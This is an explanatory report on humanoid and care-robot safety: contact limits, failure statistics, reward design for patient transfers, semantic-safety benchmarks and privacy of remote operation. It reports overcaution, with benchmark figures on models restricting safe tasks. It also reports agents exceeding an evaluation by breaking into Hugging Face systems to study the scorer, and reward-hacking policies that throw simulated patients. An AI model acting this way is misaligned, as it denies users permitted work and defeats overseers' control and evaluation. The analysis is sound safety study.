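That ratio exaggerates the danger, because the floor and the robot's own frame absorb much of the energy and the 1.6-joule limit is for pain, not serious injury. A robot can also soften a fall by bending its knees if its motors still work. But the gap is too large for contact limits to make a toppling adult-sized humanoid acceptable. Prather and Keller warn that the robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it, and someone who lives alone might have nobody to lift it off.

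Videos of small humanoids falling and getting up again are a poor guide to the danger of a larger robot falling. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions and materials has eight times the mass, and its centre of mass falls twice as far, so the fall releases 16 times the energy.

### Limits measured on healthy adults

The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 come largely from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. For brief impacts, the specification allows at least twice the resulting values, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

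Pain is a sensible limit for healthy workers because it normally begins well before injury. That margin may be much smaller for someone with brittle bones or thin skin. A person with nerve damage may not feel pain in time, and a person with advanced dementia may feel it but be unable to tell anyone. Lower speed limits would be easy to calculate, since the permitted speed is proportional to the force. If the safe force for a frail person's chest were half the standard value, the arm in the example would have to slow from 0.63 to 0.31 m/s. Finding the safe force is harder, because researchers cannot ethically test frail people to the point of injury.

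The limits also address tissue injury but not loss of balance. A push that would not hurt anyone's chest could still knock over an 85-year-old with a walking frame, and the fall could injure them. A care robot therefore needs limits on both how hard it may press and how much it may unbalance someone.

Lifting is different again, because the robot touches the person in order to apply force. A 60 kg person weighs about 590 N, and the robot has to support all of that weight where it holds them. Wide, soft arms can spread the load, but a designer cannot treat the contact as a brief accident. Hartmann and colleagues say that ISO 10218-1:2025 excludes healthcare robots and equipment for lifting people, and Prather and Keller say that helping an elderly person out of bed is beyond the current collaborative standard. An eldercare company that quotes the 140 N figure is therefore using a number that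 ISO chose for factory workers.

### Three million hours without a failure

These limits are useful only if the robot keeps to them, and it is very hard to prove that a learned policy will. Engineers can read a short conventional program and check what it does under every condition. But nobody can tell from π0's 3.3 billion parameters how the robot will move when something unfamiliar appears on camera, so engineers have to rely on testing.

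Suppose that dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). If a test of n hours produces no failures, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level is the one that would give such a clean result only 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company needs about 3 million hours without one. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 16 hours a day, would take 1,875 days, or just over five years, to reach that total. One dangerous failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

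The calculation also assumes that nothing relevant changes in those five years. But Physical Intelligence has introduced a new model about every six months, and evidence about an old model applies to a new one only if the two behave alike. Moving the robots from warehouses to bedrooms would be an even bigger change.

Real totals are far smaller. Digit has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if Digit had no dangerous failures in that time, this would only rule out failure rates above about one per 22,000 hours. A fleet of 150 robots working 16 hours a day would work 22,000 hours in about nine days. Digit also worked behind barriers, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave near people.

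Simulation and deliberately difficult tests can find failures sooner, and companies should use both. They cannot completely replace operating hours, because someone has to think of a situation to simulate it. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car makers in learning systematically from failures. Cass's company would benefit if robot makers spent more on data, but his comparison is plausible given how few humanoids have worked near people.

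### A second controller

The usual answer is to leave the learned policy uncertified and put a simpler, separate controller over it. The policy proposes a movement, and the safety controller checks a few measurable things, such as the speed of each joint and the distance to the nearest person. The controller slows or stops the robot if a value is out of range and otherwise allows the movement, even if it is unusual.

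Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller meets "performance level d". The ISO 13849-1 standard defines that level as fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the same target as in the calculation above. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of simple hardware from the known failure rates of its parts, so Agility Robotics did not have to run robots for 3 million hours to show that the controller meets this target.

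An invented example shows why duplication is so effective. A controller has two independent channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and either can stop the robot. A daily test finds a dead channel after 12 hours on average. Both channels are dead at once only if the second fails during those 12 hours, which happens at a rate of about

2 × (1/100,000) × (12/100,000) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

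or once in roughly 400 million hours. In practice, faults that disable both channels together, such as water in the casing, are more likely than two separate ones. A neural network has this problem in an extreme form. Its dangerous mistakes mostly come from what it has learned, not from worn-out parts, so two copies shown the same picture make the same mistake.

A safety controller can act only on what its sensors measure. It can enforce a speed limit, but without data on whether the cup in the gripper holds cold water or boiling tea. If the sensors miss someone, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet, the controller can't keep the robot away from them. During a patient transfer, the robot is already touching the patient and is supposed to apply large forces, so a gentle lift and a painful one may look much the same in the controller's data.

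The safety controller can command a controlled stop, but a two-legged robot must also stay balanced while it carries out the command. If the balance software is part of the uncertified system, the certified stop depends on that system.

### Robots that sit down, and robots on wheels

Barriers avoid most of these problems, and Agility Robotics relied on them until 2026, but they take up a lot of room. Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a customer cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs a plexiglass enclosure measuring 10 by 20 (presumably feet). The 150 enclosures would cover about 2,800 square metres.

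Digit 5, which the company unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without them. It gives visual and audible signals before it moves. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it moves aside or stands still when someone is at a distance, and it can fold its legs and sit if they come very close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

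Sitting down is a good solution to the missing safe state. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* gives Digit 5's weight as 129 kg, about twice that of an earlier Digit. If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 m in a fall from standing, the fall would release about 1,010 joules. If sitting down first lowered the centre of mass by 0.5 m, a fall would release about 380 joules. A sitting robot is also much less likely to topple.

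The weight also explains why Digit 5 has to avoid people instead of touching them gently. If the full 129 kg contributes to a collision with someone's chest, the contact formula gives a maximum speed of 0.32 m/s, a fifth of the assumed walking speed.

Sitting takes time, however. If it took 1.5 seconds, someone walking at 1.6 m/s would come 2.4 m closer before the robot finished. The robot would have to start early, and it may not have time to if a person steps out from behind a shelf. Sitting also interrupts the robot's work. If each encounter took ten seconds and someone passed 60 times an hour, the robot would lose a sixth of its working time.

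The bigger change is that Digit 5 detects people using AI and several vision-based sensors, running on an NVIDIA computer intended for safety functions. This makes a learned model part of a safety system whose main advantage had been that it did not depend on one. Detecting people is a much narrower task than controlling a robot, so the model is easier to test, but small error rates still matter. If 100 robots each met people 200 times a day and the detector missed one encounter in 10,000, it would miss two a day. Most of these would end harmlessly because people also avoid robots.

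Agility Robotics acknowledges the problem and says that makers must measure how well such models perform, detect their failures and watch for a decline in performance after deployment. The plan is sensible, but it is not yet evidence that Digit 5 is safe. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027. Experience with trained adults in warehouses will not show how the robot performs around children or residents with dementia.

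Other makers avoid much of the difficulty by using wheels. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and a bigger safety risk near people than similar wheeled machines. A robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base stays upright when the power goes off, so it can brake and stand still. It cannot climb stairs, but that matters little in most warehouses and nursing homes.

A wheeled robot can still tip over when it lifts someone. Suppose that a 100 kg robot has its centre of mass 0.3 m behind its front wheels and holds a person whose centre of mass is 0.4 m in front of them. The robot tips forward if the person weighs more than 75 kg, because the person's mass times 0.4 is then more than 100 × 0.3. With the same geometry, a robot as heavy as RIBA-II, at 230 kg, could hold more than 170 kg. A lifting robot's weight may therefore be what keeps it upright, even though it also makes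 the robot awkward beside a bed.

### Injuries and allegations

The best-documented deaths caused by robots involve industrial machines, not humanoids. In November 2023 an industrial robot at a vegetable-packing centre in South Korea crushed a man who was checking its sensor. South Korean media reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers. Like many such accidents, this one happened during inspection, when barriers offer little protection because a person has to go where the robot works. A robot that can detect people might be safer in that situation.

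Public evidence on humanoid safety consists mostly of videos and company statements. Agility Robotics cites demonstrations in which robots bumped into or struck people, and concludes that the robots' makers have not made safety a priority, but it competes with those makers. Videos rarely show whether anyone was hurt or what went wrong. There is no reliable injury rate for humanoids, which would require a count of the hours they spend near people. A record of collisions would also omit strain injuries caused by a faster pace of work.

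The most serious allegations about a humanoid come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, the American company behind the Helix model. He sued Figure in the US District Court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that the company dismissed several of his safety concerns because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly. Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired* (2025) reports that he says he warned executives the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull.

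According to a summary by AllMind AI, Gruendel described a malfunction in which a robot cut a gouge a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleges that Figure cut back a safety plan it had used to attract investors and fired him days after he submitted a written safety report. Figure denies the claims and says that it dismissed him for poor performance and will contest the suit.

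These are one side's allegations, not findings by a court. The gouge, if it happened as described, suggests that the robot could hit hard, but it doesn't show how hard, because a narrow metal edge can damage sheet steel with much less force than a flat palm would need. The lawsuit may not establish whether the robots were dangerous. A jury could decide that Figure fired Gruendel for raising concerns without deciding whether he was right, or accept Figure's reason for the dismissal even if the robots were dangerous. Figure could show how hard its robots hit by having an independent laboratory measure the force with a sensor at full speed and publishing the results.

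## Objectives and instructions that miss harm to people

A robot can obey every speed and force limit while gently taking away someone's walking frame. Those limits concern how it moves, not what it is trying to do. Even when the motors, sensors and safety controller all work as designed, harm can arise in three ways:

- The reward used in training leaves out something that matters, such as how the robot holds a person. This is reward misspecification: the reward gives high scores to behaviour that its designer did not want.
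- Someone gives an instruction that is harmful or ambiguous, and the robot carries it out anyway.
- The model can state the right safety rule but does not follow it when choosing an action.

### Carried by the ankles

AIREC's training includes an unusually clear case of reward misspecification. For comparison with their own method, Miller and colleagues trained a policy with a simpler reward, which rose as the robot's hands approached the simulated person and as the person approached the wheelchair. They trained it five times from different random starting points. With a distant wheelchair and an obstacle in the way, the five policies did the following:

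- One carried the person upside down by the ankles.
- Two launched the person into the air, overhead and behind the robot.
- One turned the person through a full somersault.
- One completed the transfer.

When the wheelchair was close, the policies typically threw the person, dropped them from one hand into the other, or lifted them by the head or a single thigh.

The reward for transport measured only the person's distance from the wheelchair, so throwing them towards it earned reward without any malfunction. The designers wanted the robot to hold the person throughout, but the reward formula did not require it.

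The successful policy is in some ways the most worrying, because a team that happened to train only that one would have seen a decent transfer and had little reason to suspect the reward. One good demonstration doesn't show that a reward prevents bad behaviour.

The comparison policy was a stripped-down version of the team's own method, and nobody proposed using it on patients. But its reward followed common design choices in robotics research, so the mistake is realistic.

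The team also had to fix a subtler problem in its own reward, which at first paid for accurate placement at every time step. The policy learned to rush to the chair and collect the reward for longer, at the expense of accuracy. An invented example shows why. A transfer to the nearby chair lasts up to 10 seconds, or 300 steps. Suppose that a hasty policy arrives after 100 steps with an accuracy score of 0.7, and a careful one after 200 steps with a score of 0.95. Counting only the steps after arrival:

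- The hasty policy earns 200 × 0.7 = 140.
- The careful policy earns 100 × 0.95 = 95.

The team's solution was to pay only for improvement. If u_t is the accuracy at step t, the reward becomes

r_t = u_t − u_(t−1)

These rewards add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy. If both policies start at zero, the hasty one now earns 0.7 and the careful one 0.95. Some incentive to hurry probably remains, because the training method also discounts rewards by 1% for each step of delay.

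The team also rewarded the robot for returning to its resting posture after the transfer. The robot could have earned this reward while pushing the person aside as it withdrew, so the team made the reward depend on the person staying in the chair.

### Links, a gate and a path

Miller and colleagues made three additions to stop the throwing and dragging. They tested these one at a time on an easier task, in which AIREC had to carry a ball 50 cm across to a raised box.

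"Sparse interaction edges" are links between points on the robot and points on the object it handles. When the object is a person, eight points on AIREC's base, chest, arms and hands connect to five on the person's shoulders, thighs and waist. The policy observes the length of each link and gets a higher reward as the links get shorter. With a ball as the object, a comparison policy that had links only for the robot's two hands pushed the ball with one hand. With links for its whole body, AIREC put both arms around the ball and lifted it, but then threw it.

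"Interaction gated transport" stops the robot from profiting by a throw. It multiplies the reward for moving the object by a number between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + e^((d − d₀)/k))

Here d is the longest of the chosen links, d₀ is the distance at which the reward falls by half, and k sets how sharply it falls. For a person, d₀ is 0.3 m and the chosen links run from the robot's hands and lower arms. If k were 0.05 m, the robot would get 88% of the transport reward at 0.2 m but only 2% at 0.5 m. With this gate, AIREC carried the ball instead of throwing it. It then got stuck against the side of the box, because the straight line to the goal ran through that side.

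The "hinted object path" rewards the robot for moving the object along a rough route, which for the ball leads up and over the side of the box. With this reward, AIREC was able to get the ball into the box. For a person, the path has 100 waypoints, and a point on the body only has to come within 25 cm of each. In the transfers, the policy followed the path early in training and later left it where another route worked better.

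With all three additions, all five training runs produced policies that carried the person in much the same way, to both the near and the distant chair. This is strong evidence that the new reward is better. How much each addition contributed to the handling of people is inferred from the results with the ball. The links changed both what the policy observed and how it was rewarded, so the experiment cannot separate those effects.

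The improved reward still has no term for pain. It includes terms for closeness, progress, placement and balance, but none for rib pressure or neck support. The designers chose the links to make the hold more comfortable, so comfort depends on their judgement and not on anything the policy measures. When they trained the policy with random shoves of 300 to 500 newtons to the person's chest, it learned to hold the person more tightly. A tighter grip makes a drop less likely but could injure someone with brittle bones, and the reward would not fall if it did.

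### From the mannequin to a person

The physical demonstration tested only a small part of this, because AIREC replayed a recorded movement without feedback and could not adapt. The replay ran at a third of the training speed. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, a quarter of the weight of a 60 kg person, and the team had loosely bound its wrists and knees to make it easier to handle. The bed and chair had to be in the same positions as in the simulation. People had carefully arranged the room beforehand, so "no human intervention" means only that nobody helped during the lift.

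Automatic safety stops often interrupted the lowering into the chair because several joints were close to their limits, and the team could not solve this problem directly. The team also asked an expert to do the lift by teleoperation, but the mannequin slipped faster than the operator could react. This somewhat supports learning in simulation over copying a person, though one operator's failure is weak evidence.

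Miller and colleagues name two barriers to trials with people: motor strength and safety. They calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away requires about 375 newton metres of torque at each shoulder, but AIREC is rated for 220. Their figure seems to assume that each arm carries the whole person. If two 25 kg arms shared the person's weight equally, each shoulder would need about 245 newton metres, which still exceeds AIREC's rating.

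Stronger motors exist, so they consider safety the more fundamental barrier. They want touch sensors over the robot's whole body, compliant control that limits force, and mathematical guarantees that a small change in what the robot senses will not produce a dangerous movement. Touch sensors would also let designers include pressure on the person's body in the reward. Someone would still have to decide how much discomfort is acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of a fall.

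### Instructions a robot should question

A robot that takes instructions in words needs to recognise when an instruction or situation would lead to harm, and to act accordingly. Researchers call this ability semantic safety. For example, handing someone a cup of coffee is harmless in most offices but not if the recipient is a toddler, and a limit on the robot's force can't distinguish the two cases.

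Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is the best-known test of semantic safety. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and named it after Isaac Asimov, whose story *Runaround* is about a conflict between a robot's rules. They also tried to improve models' answers with "constitutions", or lists of written rules. An AI model drafts the rules from examples of undesirable situations, and an automated process then amends them, which tends to make them more general. More general rules help in situations nobody foresaw, but they leave more to the judgement of the model that applies them.

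Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, on injury reports from American emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the most likely injury, its severity and whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk. Five people answered the same questions to establish the correct answers.

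GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the likely injury from written descriptions 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse with videos, where accuracy was 27% lower for Claude and 40% lower for GPT-5. Gemini could identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury to within 0.75 seconds on average. That is useful when a toddler is walking towards a hot stove, but a person who slips from a robot's arms reaches the floor in less time. Semantic safety can therefore keep a robot from starting a dangerous lift, but it is too slow to help the robot catch someone who is falling.

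These results are more than a year old, and testing newer models would not fix the test's own limits. The test has only 770 scenarios, AI models generated its pictures and videos, and the company that designed it also competes in it.

In July 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a reasoning model that directs other robot software. According to Parada, it measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is unsure. Google says Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume only when the area is clear. *ARC* (2026), a robot governance proposal unrelated to ARC Prize, calls such testing necessary but insufficient, because it does not establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. For example, a care home might let a robot bring a knife at lunch to one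 resident but not to another.

### Discrimination, violence and newer models

Some instructions are plainly wrong, and a robot should refuse them in any setting. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested whether language models would refuse such instructions. Its discrimination tests covered decisions such as how close a robot should come to someone, what facial expression it should show, and whom it should rescue or help at home. Models treated people differently based on descriptions of their identity. They also approved violent or unlawful actions, including taking away a person's mobility aid.

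That last result matters most for eldercare, because removing a wheelchair or walking frame requires no violence and little skill. But the models are now more than two years old, and the study tested their decisions in words and did not observe robots harming anyone.

There is newer evidence on harmful instructions. In November 2026 Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested 16 models on 1,632 tasks, using either a single picture or a sequence showing a robot at work. A model could respond in up to six ways:

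- go ahead;
- refuse;
- ask a question, because some information is missing;
- go ahead with precautions;
- recover from a failure by itself;
- call a person.

A decision counts as completely correct only if the model picks the right kind of response, identifies any risk, and proposes a workable next step. The table shows results for the picture sequences. "Harmful tasks accepted" counts only cases in which the model went straight ahead. "Safe tasks restricted" includes unnecessary questions and precautions as well as refusals.

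| Model | Completely correct | Harmful tasks accepted | Safe tasks restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.8% | 2.5% | 31.6% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 16.9% | 60.8% | 24.6% |
| RoboBrain 2.0 (7 billion parameters) | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |

The leading general models almost never went straight ahead with a harmful task, but they did not always refuse it. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a response other than refusal for 11.4% of the harmful tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 for 20.3% and Astra for 31.6%. Asking a question may do no harm, but a robot that goes ahead with precautions could still carry out a harmful request. The two models at the bottom were built for robots, and they accepted most harmful tasks. RoboBrain's figure in the last column is low because it told the robot to go ahead with nearly everything. A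 robot maker that chooses a small specialised model for speed could therefore lose much of the safety found in the large ones. *EmbodiSafety* covers physical hazards, ambiguous requests and harmful intent, but it does not repeat the discrimination tests, so it cannot show whether that problem has also shrunk.

Training small models on safety examples made them accept fewer harmful tasks but also made them too cautious. Cui and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 40,000 examples, and its acceptance of harmful tasks fell from 13.9% to zero. But it also restricted 71.9% of safe tasks, up from 47.4%, and called a person in 55.6% of the cases it could have handled itself, up from 7.1%. A care home that bought such a robot to save staff time would probably stop using it.

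The scores should be treated with some caution. All the pictures come from AI-generated video, because staging real accidents would be dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol got 32.3% of the single-picture tasks completely right without seeing the picture and 50.3% with it, so the answer can often be worked out from the wording of the instruction alone. When three further experts labelled a sample of the tasks, their majority choice differed from the official answer in 6% to 8% of cases, so even a perfect model might not score 100%.

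People have also deliberately bypassed the safeguards on robots controlled by language models, so a robot that refuses a harmful instruction in a test may still follow it in use.

### Knowing a rule and following it

A model that passes a written safety exam may still choose the wrong action. In tests by Jindal and colleagues, the average score for naming an injury was 92.3%, but the best scores for judging actions were 74% for whether an action would raise or lower the risk and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards.

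They also asked models to follow explicit rules. Under one set of rules, each of the robot's arms can lift 10 kg, the robot must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and it cannot lift more than 20 kg. The model then sees a picture and has to point to the objects the robot may lift. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of the responses broke the rules. Rules about the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors.

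The models may have broken the rules because of errors in perception or in knowledge about objects, not because they ignored the rules. For example, a model may apply a 20 kg limit correctly but misjudge the weight of a 25 kg suitcase in the picture. Training can reduce such errors. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples in which it listed each object and checked it against the rule before pointing. The trained model broke the rules less often than any other model they tested.

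*EmbodiSafety* locates the gap more precisely by checking each stage of a decision. Take the picture sequences in which the robot should continue with precautions. Astra chose that response 70.4% of the time. When it did, it identified the risk correctly in 93.9% of cases, and when it had got both right, its proposed handling was adequate in 72.9%. Multiplying these gives the share of fully correct decisions:

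0.704 × 0.939 × 0.729 ≈ 0.48

Astra failed to propose a safe response in more than a quarter of the cases where it had understood the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 failed in 20.2% of such cases. The pass mark was lenient, because a model needed to mention only half of the precautions in the reference answer.

Neither study had a robot act on the model's answers. Pointing at a picture or describing the next step is closer to action than a multiple-choice answer, but a separate model usually has to turn the plan into movements. If the plan is to carry a knife with the blade pointing down and the movement model's training data contains few examples of that, the robot may carry it blade first. The gap on real robots could therefore be larger than these tests suggest, though nobody has measured it in a comparable way.

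### Software agents that exceeded their task

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their assignment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

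Like the agents, AIREC's comparison policy pursued a score at the expense of the score's purpose. But the policy found its throws by trial and error and had no concept of a scorer, whereas the agents worked out that a scorer existed and looked for it. Better reward design may be enough for a policy that only moves joints, but a model that can reason about its own evaluation also needs limits on what it can access.

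Language models of this general kind now direct robots. Astra has run a humanoid in a kitchen, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 controls robots by calling software tools, much as a software agent does. We can only infer that such a model would exceed its task through a robot's body, since the Hugging Face incident involved only computers. For example, a care robot scored on how few calls for help go unanswered could plausibly move the call button out of a resident's reach.

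The closest to direct evidence that a model's behaviour carries over from software to robots concerns caution. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of software agents, found that GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of unauthorised tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. In *EmbodiSafety* the same model accepted about 1% of harmful tasks and restricted 37% to 53% of safe ones. The tests differ too much for a close comparison, but the pattern is similar. If models are too cautious in both settings, they might also take too much initiative in both.

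The main argument against worrying about this is that robots have narrower tasks and separate safety layers. This is convincing for a machine like Digit, because a policy that can only move totes cannot break into a computer system, and an independent controller can stop the robot whatever the policy outputs. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar combination of semantic, physical and operational safeguards. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes, but a hazard must pass through every slice to cause an accident.

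The argument gets weaker as robots become more general. ER 2 can use Google Search and any other function a developer connects, so the range of its tasks depends on its tools. A controller that checks speed and distance would also let the robot move the call button, because that movement is neither fast nor forceful. Operators can reduce the risk by connecting only the tools a job requires and by blocking certain actions, such as touching a call button or a walking frame. But each restriction removes some of the flexibility they bought a general-purpose robot for.

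## Cameras, remote operators and shared software

An eldercare robot keeps its cameras on whenever it works so that it can avoid obstacles such as walking frames. The cameras also capture anyone in the room. The images pass through software that the manufacturer can change remotely, and sometimes they go to a person in another city who is steering the robot.

### What the cameras record

A robot that switched its cameras off between tasks could not avoid someone who walked in. NEO, a humanoid for private homes made by the company 1X, has two 8.85-megapixel cameras that can each take 90 pictures a second, according to 1X's *NEO* product page. It also has four microphones. At three bytes per pixel, the uncompressed pictures would amount to

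2 × 8,850,000 × 90 × 3 ≈ 4.8 billion bytes per second

or about 17 terabytes an hour. No ordinary home connection could carry that, so the robot has to process and discard most of it on the spot. But the volume is a poor protection for privacy. If compression reduced each camera's video to 10 megabits a second, an hour would take up only 9 gigabytes, and many home connections could send it.

The data a robot sends out of the building depends partly on where its software runs. ChoZan's *NEO Home Robot* says NEO's control model, Redwood, runs on the robot itself. Redwood has 160 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as π0. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO still occasionally sends some sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, but 1X is not supposed to store it there. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, so a robot using it presumably has to send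 out what it sees all the time.

Developers also want recordings for training, because real homes contain clutter and accidents that nobody would think to stage. In an older post, *Data Collection for Embodied Learning and Smart Behavior*, 1X ranks data quality above quantity, and both above algorithms. A person guiding a robot through a new chore in a real kitchen produces the kind of data 1X values most. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). He has a commercial reason to say so, but π0.5's results in unfamiliar homes support his claim. 1X has since built a model that learns mainly from internet video. If that works well, the company will need fewer recordings of its customers.

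### Warehouse aisles and bathrooms

A warehouse robot films employees who are dressed and doing their jobs, and the employer can tell them in advance what the robot records. Digit should rarely have caught anyone on camera while it worked behind barriers, but Digit 5 has to film people to avoid them.

A contract is weak evidence that a worker consents to the cameras, because objecting may mean finding another job. Employers could also use the recordings to judge individual workers. Video collected to train a robot shows how long each person pauses between items, and the pace of work is already in dispute at Amazon. An employer could settle the concern about recordings by agreeing in writing not to use them this way.

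In a bedroom or bathroom, the robot may film someone undressed, ill or taking medication. The buyer may have agreed to being filmed, but visiting grandchildren have not. In a nursing home, a recording of a resident being washed also shows the care worker doing their job, and the two have different reasons to object. A resident with dementia may be unable to give meaningful consent.

SMARTmania reports that in 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes, and contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures. Some of the workers shared pictures, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but both iRobot and the labelling company said the sharing broke their contracts.

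### NEO's remote operators

NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body. Early owners get a robot that can do basic tasks by itself, such as fetching things and opening doors. For anything harder, they can book a session in "Expert Mode", which SMARTmania describes as follows:

1. The owner schedules a time and then admits the operator by voice or phone.
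2. The operator, a 1X employee in the United States, puts on a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through the robot's cameras, from about the eye height of an adult.
3. Lights around the robot's "ears" change colour for as long as the operator is connected.
4. The operator guides the robot through the chore, and 1X can use the session to train its model.

Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere in the world with a headset and the phone app. That might let a daughter check on her father from another city, but someone who took over her account might also be able to control the robot.

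A person controlled the robot NEO during every task in its first press trial, according to Merritt (2025) in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. Fetching a bottle of water from the fridge still took more than a minute, folding one piece of clothing took two minutes, and NEO nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X sees remote operation as a short-term step towards autonomy. An opinion article in The Robot Report argues that remote operation should be the product, with workers controlling humanoids in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities from miles away. Both plans would need many operators. 1X's Californian factory can initially make up to 10,000 robots a year. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would need at least 250 operators working 40 hours a week,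 and would have to vet and supervise them all.

1X has published several privacy measures, and each leaves a gap or costs the owner something:

| Measure | Gap or cost |
|---|---|
| The owner schedules and approves each session | No help with a problem that cannot wait |
| Ear lights show that an operator is connected | Someone who is asleep or has poor sight may not notice |
| Software can blur people | Letters on the table and medicine bottles stay visible |
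| The owner can mark rooms as off limits | The robot cannot clean those rooms |
| The owner can refuse the use of data for training | NEO may be slower to learn the household's chores |
| 1X promises not to sell the data or build a profile of the owner | Outsiders cannot easily check |

SMARTmania reports that NEO does not enter off-limits rooms at all, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes the ban as applying under remote control. The difference matters to an owner who wants the robot to clean the bathroom but does not want a remote operator controlling it there.

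Blurring people in the video feed works better for chores than for care. An operator can fold laundry without seeing anyone's face, but nobody could safely wash or lift a person who appears only as a blur. Remote operators of care robots therefore need to be people the resident would accept in the room, with training and confidentiality duties like those of other care staff.

The legal documents available when pre-orders opened covered little of this. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone placing a deposit consents to the company's privacy policy. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers website visits, orders and job applications, but does not mention the robot's cameras or microphones. The terms of sale may cover more, but under the *Pre-Order Terms* customers see them only on completing the purchase, after they have paid the deposit.

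Refusing later may also be too late, since it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind" a model's training on someone's data, according to Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). She adds that stored recordings could be exposed by a subpoena, search warrant or intruder. TechRadar also asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and 48 were happy to take part, while the largest group was unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot. Respondents were self-selected, so the poll is only a rough guide to public opinion.

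### When the connection fails

A remotely operated robot has to detect on its own when it has lost contact with its operator. It can do this by checking for regular messages and treating a long enough silence as a lost connection. If it waits 0.2 seconds while its hand moves at 0.5 m/s, the hand travels 10 cm before the robot reacts. A shorter wait reduces that distance but makes the robot stop at every brief interruption.

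The robot then needs a safe response that it can carry out alone. For most chores, it can put down what it is holding and stand still, if its balance software runs on board. But a robot holding a person has to finish lowering them, so a robot that lifts people by remote control still needs an autonomous way to put them down.

NEO has Wi-Fi and 5G, and one might take over if the other failed. 1X does not explain on its product page what the robot does if it loses both during a task.

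Scheduled sessions and rescue calls also need different arrangements. An owner who has booked an operator for Tuesday afternoon can put away private papers first. If a robot gets stuck with someone's arm in a sleeve, an operator must help at once, so somebody has to be on duty day and night, and the resident has no time to prepare. Enactic's trials of remotely operated laundry avoid this problem because folding can be left unfinished until an operator is available.

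### One fault in a thousand robots

Robots of the same model usually run the same software. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promises that NEO "grows in abilities with every software update". But an update can also give every robot the same fault, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots. In one case, each robot independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, for reasons such as a worn motor. In the other, the only danger is a software fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on a given day and would stop every robot.

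| | Independent faults | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day without failures | 37% | 99.9% |
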